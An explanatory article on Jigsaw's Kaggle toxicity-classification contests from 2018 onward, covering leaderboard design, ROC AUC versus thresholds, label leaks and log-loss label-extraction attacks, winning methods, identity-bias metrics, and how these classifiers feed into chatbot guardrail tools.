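# How public machine learning competitions shaped today's safety guardrail tooling

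## Public contests, toxicity classifiers and guardrails

In a machine learning competition, many teams build models for the same task and a computer ranks their predictions by a formula the organiser chose beforehand. Between 2018 and 2025, several organisations ran such contests on detecting harmful content. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, sponsored the most. It held five on Kaggle, a contest platform that opened in 2010 and that Google bought in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*).

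Jigsaw's contests dealt with comments on websites. Software called guardrails now does much of the same detection work for AI chatbots. It checks the text going into or coming out of an AI system, and blocks, flags or edits it. Some guardrails contain models trained on contest data, while others only look like contest entries. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how a contest works and what its scores measure.

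### How a prize contest works

The sponsor starts with a set of items, such as comments, that people have already labelled. It publishes some of them with their labels as training data, withholds the labels of the rest (the test set), and picks a single metric. In Jigsaw's 2018 contest, entrants had to give a probability for each of six kinds of toxicity for every test comment, according to the copy of the contest page in the code repository *toxic comments classification*. They uploaded the probabilities in a file, and Kaggle's server compared them with the hidden labels and returned a score.

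Kaggle computes that score on only part of the test set and shows it immediately on a public leaderboard. It keeps the score on the other part secret until the contest closes, then uses it to produce the private leaderboard and decide the prizes. *The Ladder* (2015) reports that in one contest on photo quality, teams made 1,830 submissions, and 3,600 of the 12,000 test items counted for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. DrivenData, which hosted a later contest on hateful memes, splits its test sets the same way, according to a reply in hjdeheer's forum thread *Private and public leaderboard*.

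The split exists because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels. Suppose a team makes random changes to its model and keeps only those that raise the public score. It will climb the public leaderboard even if none of the changes helps on new text, because the model is fitting the quirks of those test items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak and cites the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024.

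The leak can cause a large fall between the public and private leaderboards, but such falls seem to be the exception. In a well-known contest on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public board finished eighth on the private one after adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score (*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, 2020). Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of them Kaggle staff, argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that contests are the most rigorous form of evaluation available. They have an interest in that conclusion, but for the reliability of public rankings they rely on a separate study by Roelofs and colleagues, which found that public rankings on Kaggle predicted private rankings remarkably well. *The Ladder* also found that rescoring the photo contest with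 a method built to resist overfitting hardly changed the rankings. A public leaderboard is therefore a fair guide to which entries are good, but it is less reliable for picking the prize winner from several near-equal entries.

Hidden labels can also leak by accident. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest on radio signals in which the organisers had processed the files in order of class and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could work out the labels from the metadata. One defence is to withhold the whole test set and have entrants submit code, which the platform runs on a machine with no network connection. Jigsaw's 2025 contest worked this way, with a limit of 12 hours per run, according to TheJoAI's event listing, *Jigsaw*.

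### What a classifier produces, and where it sits

The models that teams entered in the Jigsaw contests were text classifiers, which take a piece of text and return a number for each label, usually between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A high number for the label "toxic" means that the text resembles comments that annotators marked as toxic. The resemblance can be shallow. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, three members of the content-moderation company Unitary report that a complaint about writing "this stupid essay" scored 99.7 percent for toxicity, but only 0.05 percent without the word "stupid".

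A guardrail turns a classifier's score into a decision by applying a rule, normally a threshold at or above which it treats the text as harmful. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*, for example, passes a user's prompt to a classifier, either whole or sentence by sentence, compares the score with a threshold that the developer can set, and reports whether the prompt may go on to the chatbot.

An input check screens a user's prompt before the chatbot answers it, and an output check screens the answer before the user sees it. A classifier can also serve as a pretraining filter, which removes text from a corpus before anyone trains a language model on it. If an input check blocks a harmless prompt, it annoys one user, who may complain, but if a pretraining filter deletes a harmless document, it leaves a gap in what the model learns, and probably nobody notices. Developers rarely rely on one check.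 Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, summarising the International AI Safety Report, describes filters on inputs and outputs as one layer among several, alongside training the model to refuse.

The first input and output checks for language models borrowed classifiers from ordinary content moderation. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) names two, OpenAI's moderation service and Jigsaw's Perspective API, which returns toxicity scores for comments. Both had a fixed set of labels and were poorly suited to long conversations. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which toxicity classifiers trained on social-media text did substantially worse on real conversations between users and a chatbot. People give chatbots instructions and ask them to play roles, which they seldom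 do in a comment thread.

Many developers have since turned to guard models, language models trained to judge whether a prompt or response is safe, usually against a list of harm categories. These models are often large, with 7 to 22 billion parameters by Stepanov and Smechov's count, and they slow down every exchange they check. For that reason, *Opir* returns to compact classifiers, some with under 100 million parameters, so contest-style classifiers are still being developed in 2026.

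### ROC AUC, thresholds and false alarms

The 2018 contest, in its final form, ranked entries by ROC AUC, and so did the 2020 one. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name that Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine learning course, traces to wartime radar. The number has a simpler meaning than the name suggests. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If S₁ is the score of the harmful item and S₀ that of the harmless one, then

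AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

where a tie counts as half a success. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A classifier might score two harmful comments 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.45 and 0.3. Each harmful comment can be paired with each harmless one, which gives four pairs. The harmful comment scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.45, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

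Dividing every score by ten gives the harmful comments 0.09 and 0.04 and the harmless ones 0.045 and 0.03. The order doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.75. But a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 now flags none of the comments, whereas before it caught the worst one.

This holds generally, and *proxymate* (2026) gives the short proof. A transformation that always keeps the higher score higher leaves each pairwise comparison unchanged, and AUC depends only on those comparisons. Such rescaling therefore can't improve the AUC of a classifier that ranks badly. Entrants in 2018 understood this. When a beginner on the forum thread *Kaggle NLP Competition* asked whether to push predictions closer to 0 and 1 before submitting them, the answer was that only rank mattered.

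Anyone who deploys a classifier needs measures that, unlike the AUC, depend on the threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The table below gives these measures for the four comments. The AUC is 0.75 in every row.

| Scores | Threshold | Items flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
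|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Original | 0.4 | 3 | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| Divided by ten | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Divided by ten | 0.04 | 3 | 67% | 100% | 50% |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, also depends on how common harmful items are. A tool might catch 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 prompts it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is only about 15%. On a test set that was half harmful, its precision would be about 95%, so a figure from one collection of text can be badly wrong for another.

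Other metrics do penalize wrongly scaled scores. The 2018 contest began with one of them, log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct label. On the four comments, log loss is 0.49 with the original scores and 1.43 after the division by ten (lower is better). Partway through, Jigsaw switched to ROC AUC. The official notice gave changes in the dataset as the reason. An entrant's blog post, *Kaggle* (2018), welcomed the switch because teams had been spending their effort under log loss on "silly post-processing" of their scores.

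One good argument for using AUC in a contest is that it rewards telling harmful comments from harmless ones and doesn't change when scores are rescaled. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a paper on medical prediction, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) grant that a metric without thresholds is convenient for comparing new methods. But they object that it ignores calibration (whether, for example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are positive) and treats all errors as equally serious. Google's course leaves the threshold to the deployer because errors differ in seriousness, so someone more worried about false alarms should set it higher than someone more worried about missed cases.

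A deployer can often take the winning model and set a threshold afterwards, but the model with the best AUC may not be the best once the threshold is set. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) compared 11 systems that judge whether generated text is faithful to its source, using nine datasets. ANLI had the highest average AUC, 81.5, and Q2 was third with 80.7. Opitz then set each system's threshold on eight datasets and measured its accuracy on the ninth, repeating this for each dataset. Q2 now came first with 75.0%, against 74.0% for ANLI. The margins are small and the task is not toxicity, so the result shows only that the order can change. Still, the test mimics what happens when a company uses a ready-made classifier on its own text.

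Guard models still have this problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident and were badly calibrated on jailbreak prompts. AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, so a contest scored by AUC leaves the choice of threshold to whoever deploys the model.

### The contests, 2018 to 2025

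The contest tracker clist.by supplies the months for the first three Jigsaw contests, and Jigsaw's *Research* page the sizes of their datasets.

- **March 2018:** Toxic Comment Classification Challenge (Jigsaw), on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
- **July 2019:** Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification (Jigsaw), on about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that had closed in 2017.
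- **June 2020:** Multilingual Toxic Comment Classification (Jigsaw), which reused the data of the first two. Saifee, in *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution*, confirms that ROC AUC decided it.
- **2020:** Hateful Memes Challenge (Facebook), on pictures with captions.
- **January 2022:** Rate Severity of Toxic Comments (Jigsaw), with $50,000 in prizes, according to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. The month is that of the entry deadline.
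- **From 2023:** contests in which people attack chatbots and the organisers collect the attacks.
- **2025:** Agile Community Rules Classification (Jigsaw), on whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule.

### Three kinds of influence

A contest can shape a later tool in more than one way, and the evidence each way requires is different.

Direct reuse means that the tool contains contest data or a model trained on it. This is the easiest kind of influence to establish because file names and documentation record it. Unitary's staff say in Scientific American that they could find no publicly released model from the first three Jigsaw contests. They therefore trained their own models on the contest data, one for each contest, and published them as a software library called Detoxify. Protect AI's scanner loads a Unitary model. The data is also available separately, as Hugging Face, a site where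 developers share models and datasets, offers the 2019 comments as a download. The influence also ran the other way, since the page for the severity contest, copied in *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, suggested Unitary's model as a starting point.

A developer can also copy the labels or the metric while collecting new data, but only distinctive choices are good evidence of this. A label named "severe toxic", or a question asking annotators whether a comment would make them leave a discussion, very likely came from Jigsaw. Using ROC AUC is much weaker evidence, because radiologists and psychologists used it long before Kaggle existed and a developer could have learned it from any textbook.

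Some guardrail tools do much the same thing as contest entries, though nothing shows that one came from the other. *Opir*, for example, returns a safe or unsafe verdict with a confidence score, and it can attach several toxicity labels to one text, including threats, harassment and hate. This set-up would be familiar to anyone who entered the 2018 Jigsaw contest. Yet Stepanov and Smechov list only synthetic prompts and parts of existing safety datasets as training sources, and none of these is a Jigsaw contest. The similar labels could have arisen independently, since anyone sorting abusive text is likely to choose threats and hate as categories. Two of the existing datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, come from earlier guard-model projects, so ruling out an indirect link would require tracing their sources too.

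## The 2018 Wikipedia toxic comment contest

The data for Jigsaw's first contest goes back to a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles and each other's conduct on talk pages. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) tried to measure how many of these editors are abusive. Wulczyn worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon worked for Jigsaw. They extracted 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015. Since that was too many to read, they paid crowd workers to label a small part, trained a classifier on those labels and used it to score the rest.

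The crowd workers judged only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly sampled comments to be attacks, which was too few to train on. Wulczyn and colleagues added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The rate in the combined set of 115,737 comments was 11.7%, about 13 times the rate in the random sample. A classifier trained on this set has many examples of abuse to learn from, but much of that abuse is the kind that gets people blocked on Wikipedia.

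At least ten people judged each comment, and they often disagreed. The researchers trained classifiers on either the majority view, recorded as 0 or 1, or the share of people who saw an attack, so that seven out of ten became 0.7. The shares gave a higher ROC AUC for all four kinds of simple classifier they tested, even though the test treated the majority view as the correct answer. The best classifier reached 0.966, and the researchers judged it as good as the pooled opinion of three crowd workers. The contest left out the shares and recorded only whether a majority of annotators chose each label, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library.

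The study passed on its metric, ROC AUC, which the contest also ended up using, and its data, which were released publicly. *Studying How to Make Wikipedia Less Toxic* (Joshua New, 2017) announced the release of the personal-attack labels in February 2017, ten months before the contest data appeared. A companion release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, covered over 100,000 talk-page comments that crowd workers had rated as toxic or healthy.

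### Six labels without definitions

Jigsaw published the contest data in December 2017, according to *A Survey of Toxic Comment Classification Methods* (2021). Each comment could have several of six labels, or none. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) gives the number of comments with each label. The shares below assume that these counts cover the 159,571 training comments and the 63,978 scored test comments together. This assumption fits the average of about 0.2 labels per comment that later users of the data report.

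| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
| insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| identity_hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
| severe_toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| threat | 689 | 0.3% |

The six labels did not come from the attack study, which asked crowd workers whom an attack was aimed at but not what kind of abuse it was. According to the contest page, Jigsaw wanted several labels because the models it then offered to websites didn't let them choose which kinds of toxicity to look for, and some sites might accept profanity but not other abuse. That reason would have justified many other lists equally well, and Jigsaw does not appear to have published a reason for choosing these six. As of 2021 it had not released official definitions of them either, according to the *Survey*, and *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* adds that the annotation procedure is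 not described.

Even "toxic", the only term Jigsaw defined, is not entirely clear. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out that Jigsaw's rating instructions let annotators apply the label if either condition held.

The labels also mix different kinds of judgement. "Severe toxic" is a matter of degree, "obscene" depends mostly on vocabulary, "threat" concerns what the writer says will happen, and "identity hate" depends on who is being attacked. A friendly comment full of swear words could be obscene but fit no other label, while a polite death threat might contain no word that a classifier associates with abuse. Anyone who reuses the list has to decide separately how to handle each label. Even so, the names have lasted, and a content-moderation dataset from Guardrails AI, which makes guardrail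 software, includes a file of test labels with exactly these six columns.

In its final form the contest gave all six labels equal weight. Kaggle computed the AUC for each column and averaged them:

score = (AUC₁ + AUC₂ + … + AUC₆) / 6.

There were about 31 times as many toxic comments as threats, so ranking one threat badly lowered a team's score about 31 times as much as ranking one toxic comment equally badly. This stopped teams from ignoring the rare labels. It also meant that a few hundred comments, labelled by a procedure nobody had described, determined a sixth of the score.

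### The leak and the change of metric

Part of the data was discovered to be already public while the contest was running. The blog post *Kaggle*, by a member of a team that finished in the top 1%, calls this a data leak but does not name the file. It was most likely *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, because that file contains toxicity ratings for the same kind of comment, and TensorFlow's catalogue refers readers to it for details of the contest data. An entrant who found a test comment there could have copied its toxicity rating without building a classifier. The rating would also have helped predict the other five labels, since a comment that most people consider healthy is unlikely to be a threat.

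Jigsaw responded by collecting and labelling new comments for a new test set and extended the contest by a month. According to the same blog post, the new comments had a slightly different distribution from the training data, and its author thought this became one of the contest's main difficulties. On 30 January 2018, Jigsaw also replaced log loss with the averaged ROC AUC.

Log loss rewards a team for getting the overall level of its scores right, whether or not its model can tell comments apart. Suppose that a team gives every comment the same probability p of being toxic, and that a share q of them really are. The log loss is then

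L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. If 10% of the training comments are toxic, a team might submit 0.10 throughout. If only 5% of the test comments are toxic, this scores 0.215, and changing every prediction to 0.05 improves the score to 0.199. The team has cut its loss by 8% with a "model" that still can't distinguish a threat from a thank-you note.

The team doesn't even need to guess the share of toxic comments in the test set, because the leaderboard gives it away. Rearranging the formula gives

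q = (L + ln(1 − p)) / ln((1 − p) / p).

With p = 0.10 and a returned score of 0.215, q is 0.05. The team can then shift its real model's scores to fit. The blog post doesn't describe exactly how teams were post-processing their predictions, but this kind of adjustment is consistent with the complaint in it.

This also fits Jigsaw's official explanation for the switch to ROC AUC, which mentioned only the changes in the dataset. With new label frequencies in the test set, competitors would have gained more under the old metric by adjusting the overall level of their scores, so the contest would have depended even more on estimating those adjustments. Shifting all the scores up or down does not improve ROC AUC.

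### Reading test labels off a leaderboard

A log-loss leaderboard can reveal more than frequencies. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed that it can reveal the labels of individual test items. The trick is to choose predictions so that every possible combination of labels produces a different score. If an entrant gives one comment a 0.9 probability of being toxic and another 0.6, there are four possibilities:

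| First comment | Second comment | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| toxic | toxic | 0.308 |
| toxic | harmless | 0.511 |
| harmless | toxic | 1.407 |
| harmless | harmless | 1.609 |

A returned score of 1.407 is possible only if the first comment is harmless and the second is toxic. In a larger test set, the entrant sets every other prediction to 0.5. Each of those comments then adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the total whatever its label, so the entrant can subtract these amounts and look up the remainder in the table. Repeating this with new comments reveals every label in the test set.

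Whitehill tried it in 2017 on a Kaggle contest about cervical cancer screening, where entrants had to sort images into three classes. In the first stage, the leaderboard reported log loss on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. Whitehill probed up to six images at a time and reached a perfect score of 0.00000 after 98 submissions, ranking fourth out of 848 without training a classifier or downloading the training images. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger test set. Whitehill had entered equal probabilities for the remaining 75% of the images, and fell to 225th.

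Entrants usually don't know which test items count towards the public score. Whitehill also simulated this, with 2,048 items of which 512 counted. When the leaderboard showed five decimal places, the attack recovered 94% of the labels on average. Rounding to one decimal place reduced this to 39%, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Whitehill recommended ranking contestants only on items that the leaderboard had never scored, because contestants can easily get round a limit on daily submissions with extra accounts.

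Later work removed some of the practical limits in theory. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) showed that a single score can in principle reveal every label in a test set. Roughly, the attacker assigns a different prime number to each item and picks the predictions so that the score encodes the product of the positive items' primes. Any whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the product identifies those items. For a large test set, the attack needs far more digits of the score than a leaderboard displays. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) extended the result to any number of classes and to scores with added noise.

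Probably no one could have stolen all the Jigsaw labels this way. A test set of the final size has 63,978 comments with six labels each, or 383,868 labels. Whitehill obtained about five labels per submission. At that rate, with five submissions a day, extracting the whole set would have taken about 40 years. Estimating how common each label was would have taken only about six submissions, so adjusting the scores was the easier exploit.

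The change from log loss to ROC AUC mostly prevented both problems. Log loss adds up a separate term for each item, which lets an attacker isolate a few of them, whereas AUC depends on comparisons between pairs of items. Whitehill had already shown that exact AUC scores can also reveal a few labels, but that the method becomes impractical on all but small test sets.

### What won

More than 4,500 teams took part, and their scores were remarkably close. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, published a linear model on Kaggle that became a popular starting point. It counts words and short phrases, gives more weight to those that are relatively more frequent in toxic comments, and adds up the weights. It can distinguish "you are not an idiot" from "you are an idiot" only through the phrases it has counted. Howard's version scored 0.9770 on the public leaderboard. *Kaggle* tuned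 it to 0.9821 on the private one.

Most strong entries used recurrent neural networks, which process a comment word by word and update an internal summary after each one. They started from word embeddings that other people had already computed from huge collections of text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. The embeddings that worked best for this team, fastText, represent unfamiliar words using fragments of them, which helps with misspelt insults. The best single model known to the blog post's author came from the third-placed team and scored 0.9869. It combined two sets of embeddings with a two-layer recurrent network and also used the share of words written in capitals as an input.

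Almost everyone near the top used an ensemble. The blog's team trained about 35 models and fitted two more to combine their outputs. The average of those two scored 0.9872, 0.0002 short of a gold medal. A student team, Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues, placed only 1,074th with the 0.9858 it reported in *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*.

| Entry | Public score | Private score | Pairs in the wrong order (private) |
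|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned linear model | 0.9813 | 0.9821 | 1.79% |
| Mulyukov and colleagues | 0.9866 | 0.9858 | 1.42% |
| Best known single model | – | 0.9869 | 1.31% |
| Ensemble of about 35 models | 0.9875 | 0.9872 | 1.28% |
| Winning team | 0.9890 | 0.9885 | 1.15% |

The last column is 1 minus the private score. By that measure, the winner made about a third fewer errors than the linear model. The absolute gain was 0.64 percentage points, and a single neural network achieved most of it. The blog post's author thought the linear model might be the more practical choice because it was much faster to train and easier to deploy. That seems a reasonable trade for a site that has to screen every comment as it arrives.

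Scores this high also overstate how well the models detected rare labels. If the winner's AUC for threats equaled its average across all labels, about 730 non-threats ranked above the average threat in the test set, which probably contained only about 200 threats. A moderator reading the ranked list from the top would have spent most of the time on comments that weren't threats.

The winning team's most distinctive method was to translate comments out of English and back. It put each comment through French, German and Spanish, which produced three paraphrases with, presumably, the same toxicity. During training these served as extra examples. The team kept each comment and its paraphrases together when it set data aside for validation, since otherwise it would have tested models on rewordings of what they had just learned. At test time it scored all the versions of a comment and averaged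 the results. The team tested the two uses separately on one recurrent network:

| Use of translations | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9862 |
| At test time only | 0.9865 |
| In training only | 0.9867 |
| Both | 0.9874 |

Together they added 0.0012, more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because a model trained on machine-translated English makes better use of machine-translated test comments.

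The team's second method was pseudo-labelling. They trained a model on the labelled comments, used it to predict labels for the test comments, and then trained again on both. This raised the score from 0.9880 to 0.9885. Pseudo-labelling exposes the model to the text of the test comments, though it adds no information about which of them are toxic. Mulyukov and colleagues call the technique a "killer method" when training and test data differ, as they did here.

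Entrants disagreed about how much cleaning the text had helped. The blog's team wrote more than 400 lines of code to normalise spelling and symbols, found that it made no difference, and reported that the top teams had the same experience. On the forum *Kaggle NLP Competition*, a gold medallist listed text cleaning among the main ideas behind a winning entry. That cleaning included replacing words that the embeddings didn't cover, so the benefit may have come mostly from matching the embeddings' vocabulary rather than from tidier text.

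### Tuning, fitting and cheating

Some of these gains would help on any new comment, while others depended on the particular test set. Ordinary tuning uses only the training data. In cross-validation, a team divides that data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Teams used this method to choose embeddings, network sizes and ensemble weights. The gold medallist on the forum also used it to choose which final submission to enter, and credited that choice with a gain of 12 places on the private leaderboard.

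Choosing by the public score is riskier. Kaggle lets entrants share code and predictions during a contest, and towards the end many were averaging their own predictions with published ones. One forum member complained that it was turning into a "blending competition". Another thought people were overfitting to the leaderboard because so many had used the same submission. A third disagreed, and was sure that public scores moved exactly in line with cross-validation for about the top 100 teams. Blending other people's predictions was allowed, and it can produce a better classifier because the errors of different models partly cancel out. But if a team tries many blends and keeps the one with the best public score, that score is probably partly due to chance.

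Pseudo-labelling is harder to classify. The winning team described it openly, and it requires no hidden labels. But it adapts the model to the comments that will decide the prize, because Kaggle releases the texts of the private test set along with the public ones. Someone running a guardrail can't see future prompts. They could get some of the same benefit by retraining regularly on recent traffic, but the model would always be adapting to past prompts. At least part of the gain from 0.9880 to 0.9885 is therefore specific to the contest.

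A score obtained by copying labels from an earlier release, or by extracting them with Whitehill's method, does not measure how well any classifier works. Whitehill calls the extraction attack "cheating". The entrants' accounts of the Jigsaw contest describe score adjustments and heavy blending, but none reports that a team was caught stealing labels.

### Little overfitting, but on the same kind of text

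*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measured how far repeated submissions had inflated public scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, by comparing the submissions' public and private scores. If teams had mainly been fitting the public test items, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stayed the same.

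Overfitting to the public scores was rare. The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and private scores rose with public scores in all but one. The exception was a contest on robots whose organisers had not split the test set at random. Average differences between public and private accuracy were mostly within two percentage points in either direction, and the largest came from contests with tiny or badly split test sets. The top 10% of submissions showed somewhat more overfitting, but the effect was small. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, so the researchers don't rule out mild overfitting. They suggest that a test set of at least 10,000 items gives reasonable protection, and Jigsaw's was six times that size.

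Forty of the 120 contests used AUC. For these, Roelofs and colleagues had only total scores, not results for individual items, so they could not calculate error bars, but the overall results were similar. They don't discuss the Jigsaw contest separately, but the figures in *Kaggle* agree with theirs. Of eight of that team's models and ensembles, seven scored 0.0003 to 0.0013 lower on the private leaderboard than on the public one, and the linear model scored slightly higher.

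The study was designed to compare scores, not rankings, although Kaggle's staff have cited it as evidence about rankings. The difference matters in the Jigsaw contest because the scores of the winner and the 1,074th-place team were only 0.0027 apart. A random change of 0.0005 in a team's score could therefore move it many places without any overfitting.

A more important limit is that Kaggle normally makes its public and private leaderboards by shuffling and dividing one pool of items, so both test models on the same kind of text by the same kind of people. Agreement between them shows that a model has not merely memorised the quirks of one part, but not how well it will do on text from elsewhere. Roelofs and colleagues did not study such changes in distribution, but they suspect that these are a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets.

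The Jigsaw contest provides a small test of this, because its replacement test set differed from the training data even though both came from Wikipedia talk pages. On the forum, one entrant reported that their network scored 0.9876 in cross-validation and 0.9842 on the public leaderboard. Another reported a fall from 0.987 to 0.9811. These are informal reports, and cross-validation can be somewhat optimistic for other reasons. Still, the drops of 0.003 to 0.006 are several times larger than the differences between the public and private scores. The larger drop nearly equals the gap between the tuned linear model and the winner.

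The share of harmful text can change far more than that, even within Wikipedia, and precision changes with it. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments would have a precision of about 70% on the mixture that Wulczyn and colleagues labelled, but only about 14% on their random sample. A leaderboard score wouldn't show this difference, since AUC doesn't depend on how common the attacks are.

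Later research has often made the test even easier. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) randomly splits the 159,571 training comments into its own training, validation and test sets, and states that most published results on this data do the same. The reason it gives is that Kaggle withholds the test labels, but Jigsaw released them after the contest. Scores from these random splits can't be compared with the 2018 leaderboard and don't reflect the change in distribution that made the contest difficult.

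## The 2019 contest on bias against identity groups

A classifier can rank comments very well overall and still fail on one subject. For example, Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that models trained on Wikipedia comments gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores.

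Users found the same problem in Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (2023) gives the example of "I am a lesbian", which scored 0.51, higher than "I am a man". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had tested the model on held-out comments and audited the raters' labels, but neither step revealed the problem. The held-out comments presumably had the same bias as the training comments, so learning that bias did not lower the model's test score.

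Word counts show that the slant varied by word. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of comments were toxic, this implies that roughly three in five comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that treated the word itself as abuse would usually have been right. The same calculation for "black" gives about 11%, close to the average. Google's claim that most comments mentioning race, religion or gender were toxic therefore seems too broad.

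To reduce the bias, Dixon and colleagues added to the training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting identity words into templates such as "I hate all ...". The average AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. On ordinary comments, the new model did about as well as the original. Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, which Jigsaw's second contest supplied.

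### Comments, raters and identity labels

The comments came from the Civil Comments platform. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments and 97,320 in each of the public and private test sets. Raters marked each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and entrants had to predict the share of raters who chose very toxic or toxic. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, report up to ten raters per comment. Khan (2023), in *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning*, reports that some comments had as many as a thousand, and gives "haha you guys are a bunch of losers" as an example of a comment with a target of 0.89.

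This restored the information about disagreement that the 2018 contest had discarded. Entrants could train on the shares, but for scoring, a comment counted as toxic if its share was at least 0.5. By that rule, 8% of the training comments were toxic.

Jigsaw also asked raters which identity groups each comment referred to. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). The lists covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. People can recognise "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people, which a search for identity words would probably miss.

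Only about 450,000 comments received these labels, 405,130 of them in the training data by Vaidya and colleagues' count. Jigsaw used earlier models to preselect some of them so that raters would see identity references often. Among the labelled comments, toxicity varied widely by subject:

| Comments | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All training comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Mentioning women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
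| Mentioning men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Mentioning transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Mentioning gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

These differences ruled out the pinned AUC, the measure of bias that Dixon and colleagues had used. To calculate it, they mixed comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset and took the AUC of the mixture. Jigsaw's team later found that the result changes with the share of toxic comments in each group, even if the classifier treats the groups alike. The pinned AUC also combines false alarms and missed abuse in one number, so one can mask the other.

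### Three AUCs for each group

Borkan and colleagues replaced the pinned AUC with three separate ones. For a group g, they divide the test comments into four sets: toxic comments that mention the group (T_g), harmless comments that mention it (H_g), and toxic and harmless comments that don't (T_b and H_b, where b stands for "background"). If AUC(T, H) is the AUC on the toxic comments in T and the harmless ones in H, then:

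- Subgroup AUC = AUC(T_g, H_g)
- BPSN AUC = AUC(T_b, H_g)
- BNSP AUC = AUC(T_g, H_b)

A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier can't distinguish abuse of a group from ordinary talk about it. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic) is low when harmless comments about the group score higher than real abuse in comments on other subjects, which leads to false alarms. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") is low when abuse of the group scores lower than harmless comments on other subjects, so a tool is likely to miss the abuse.

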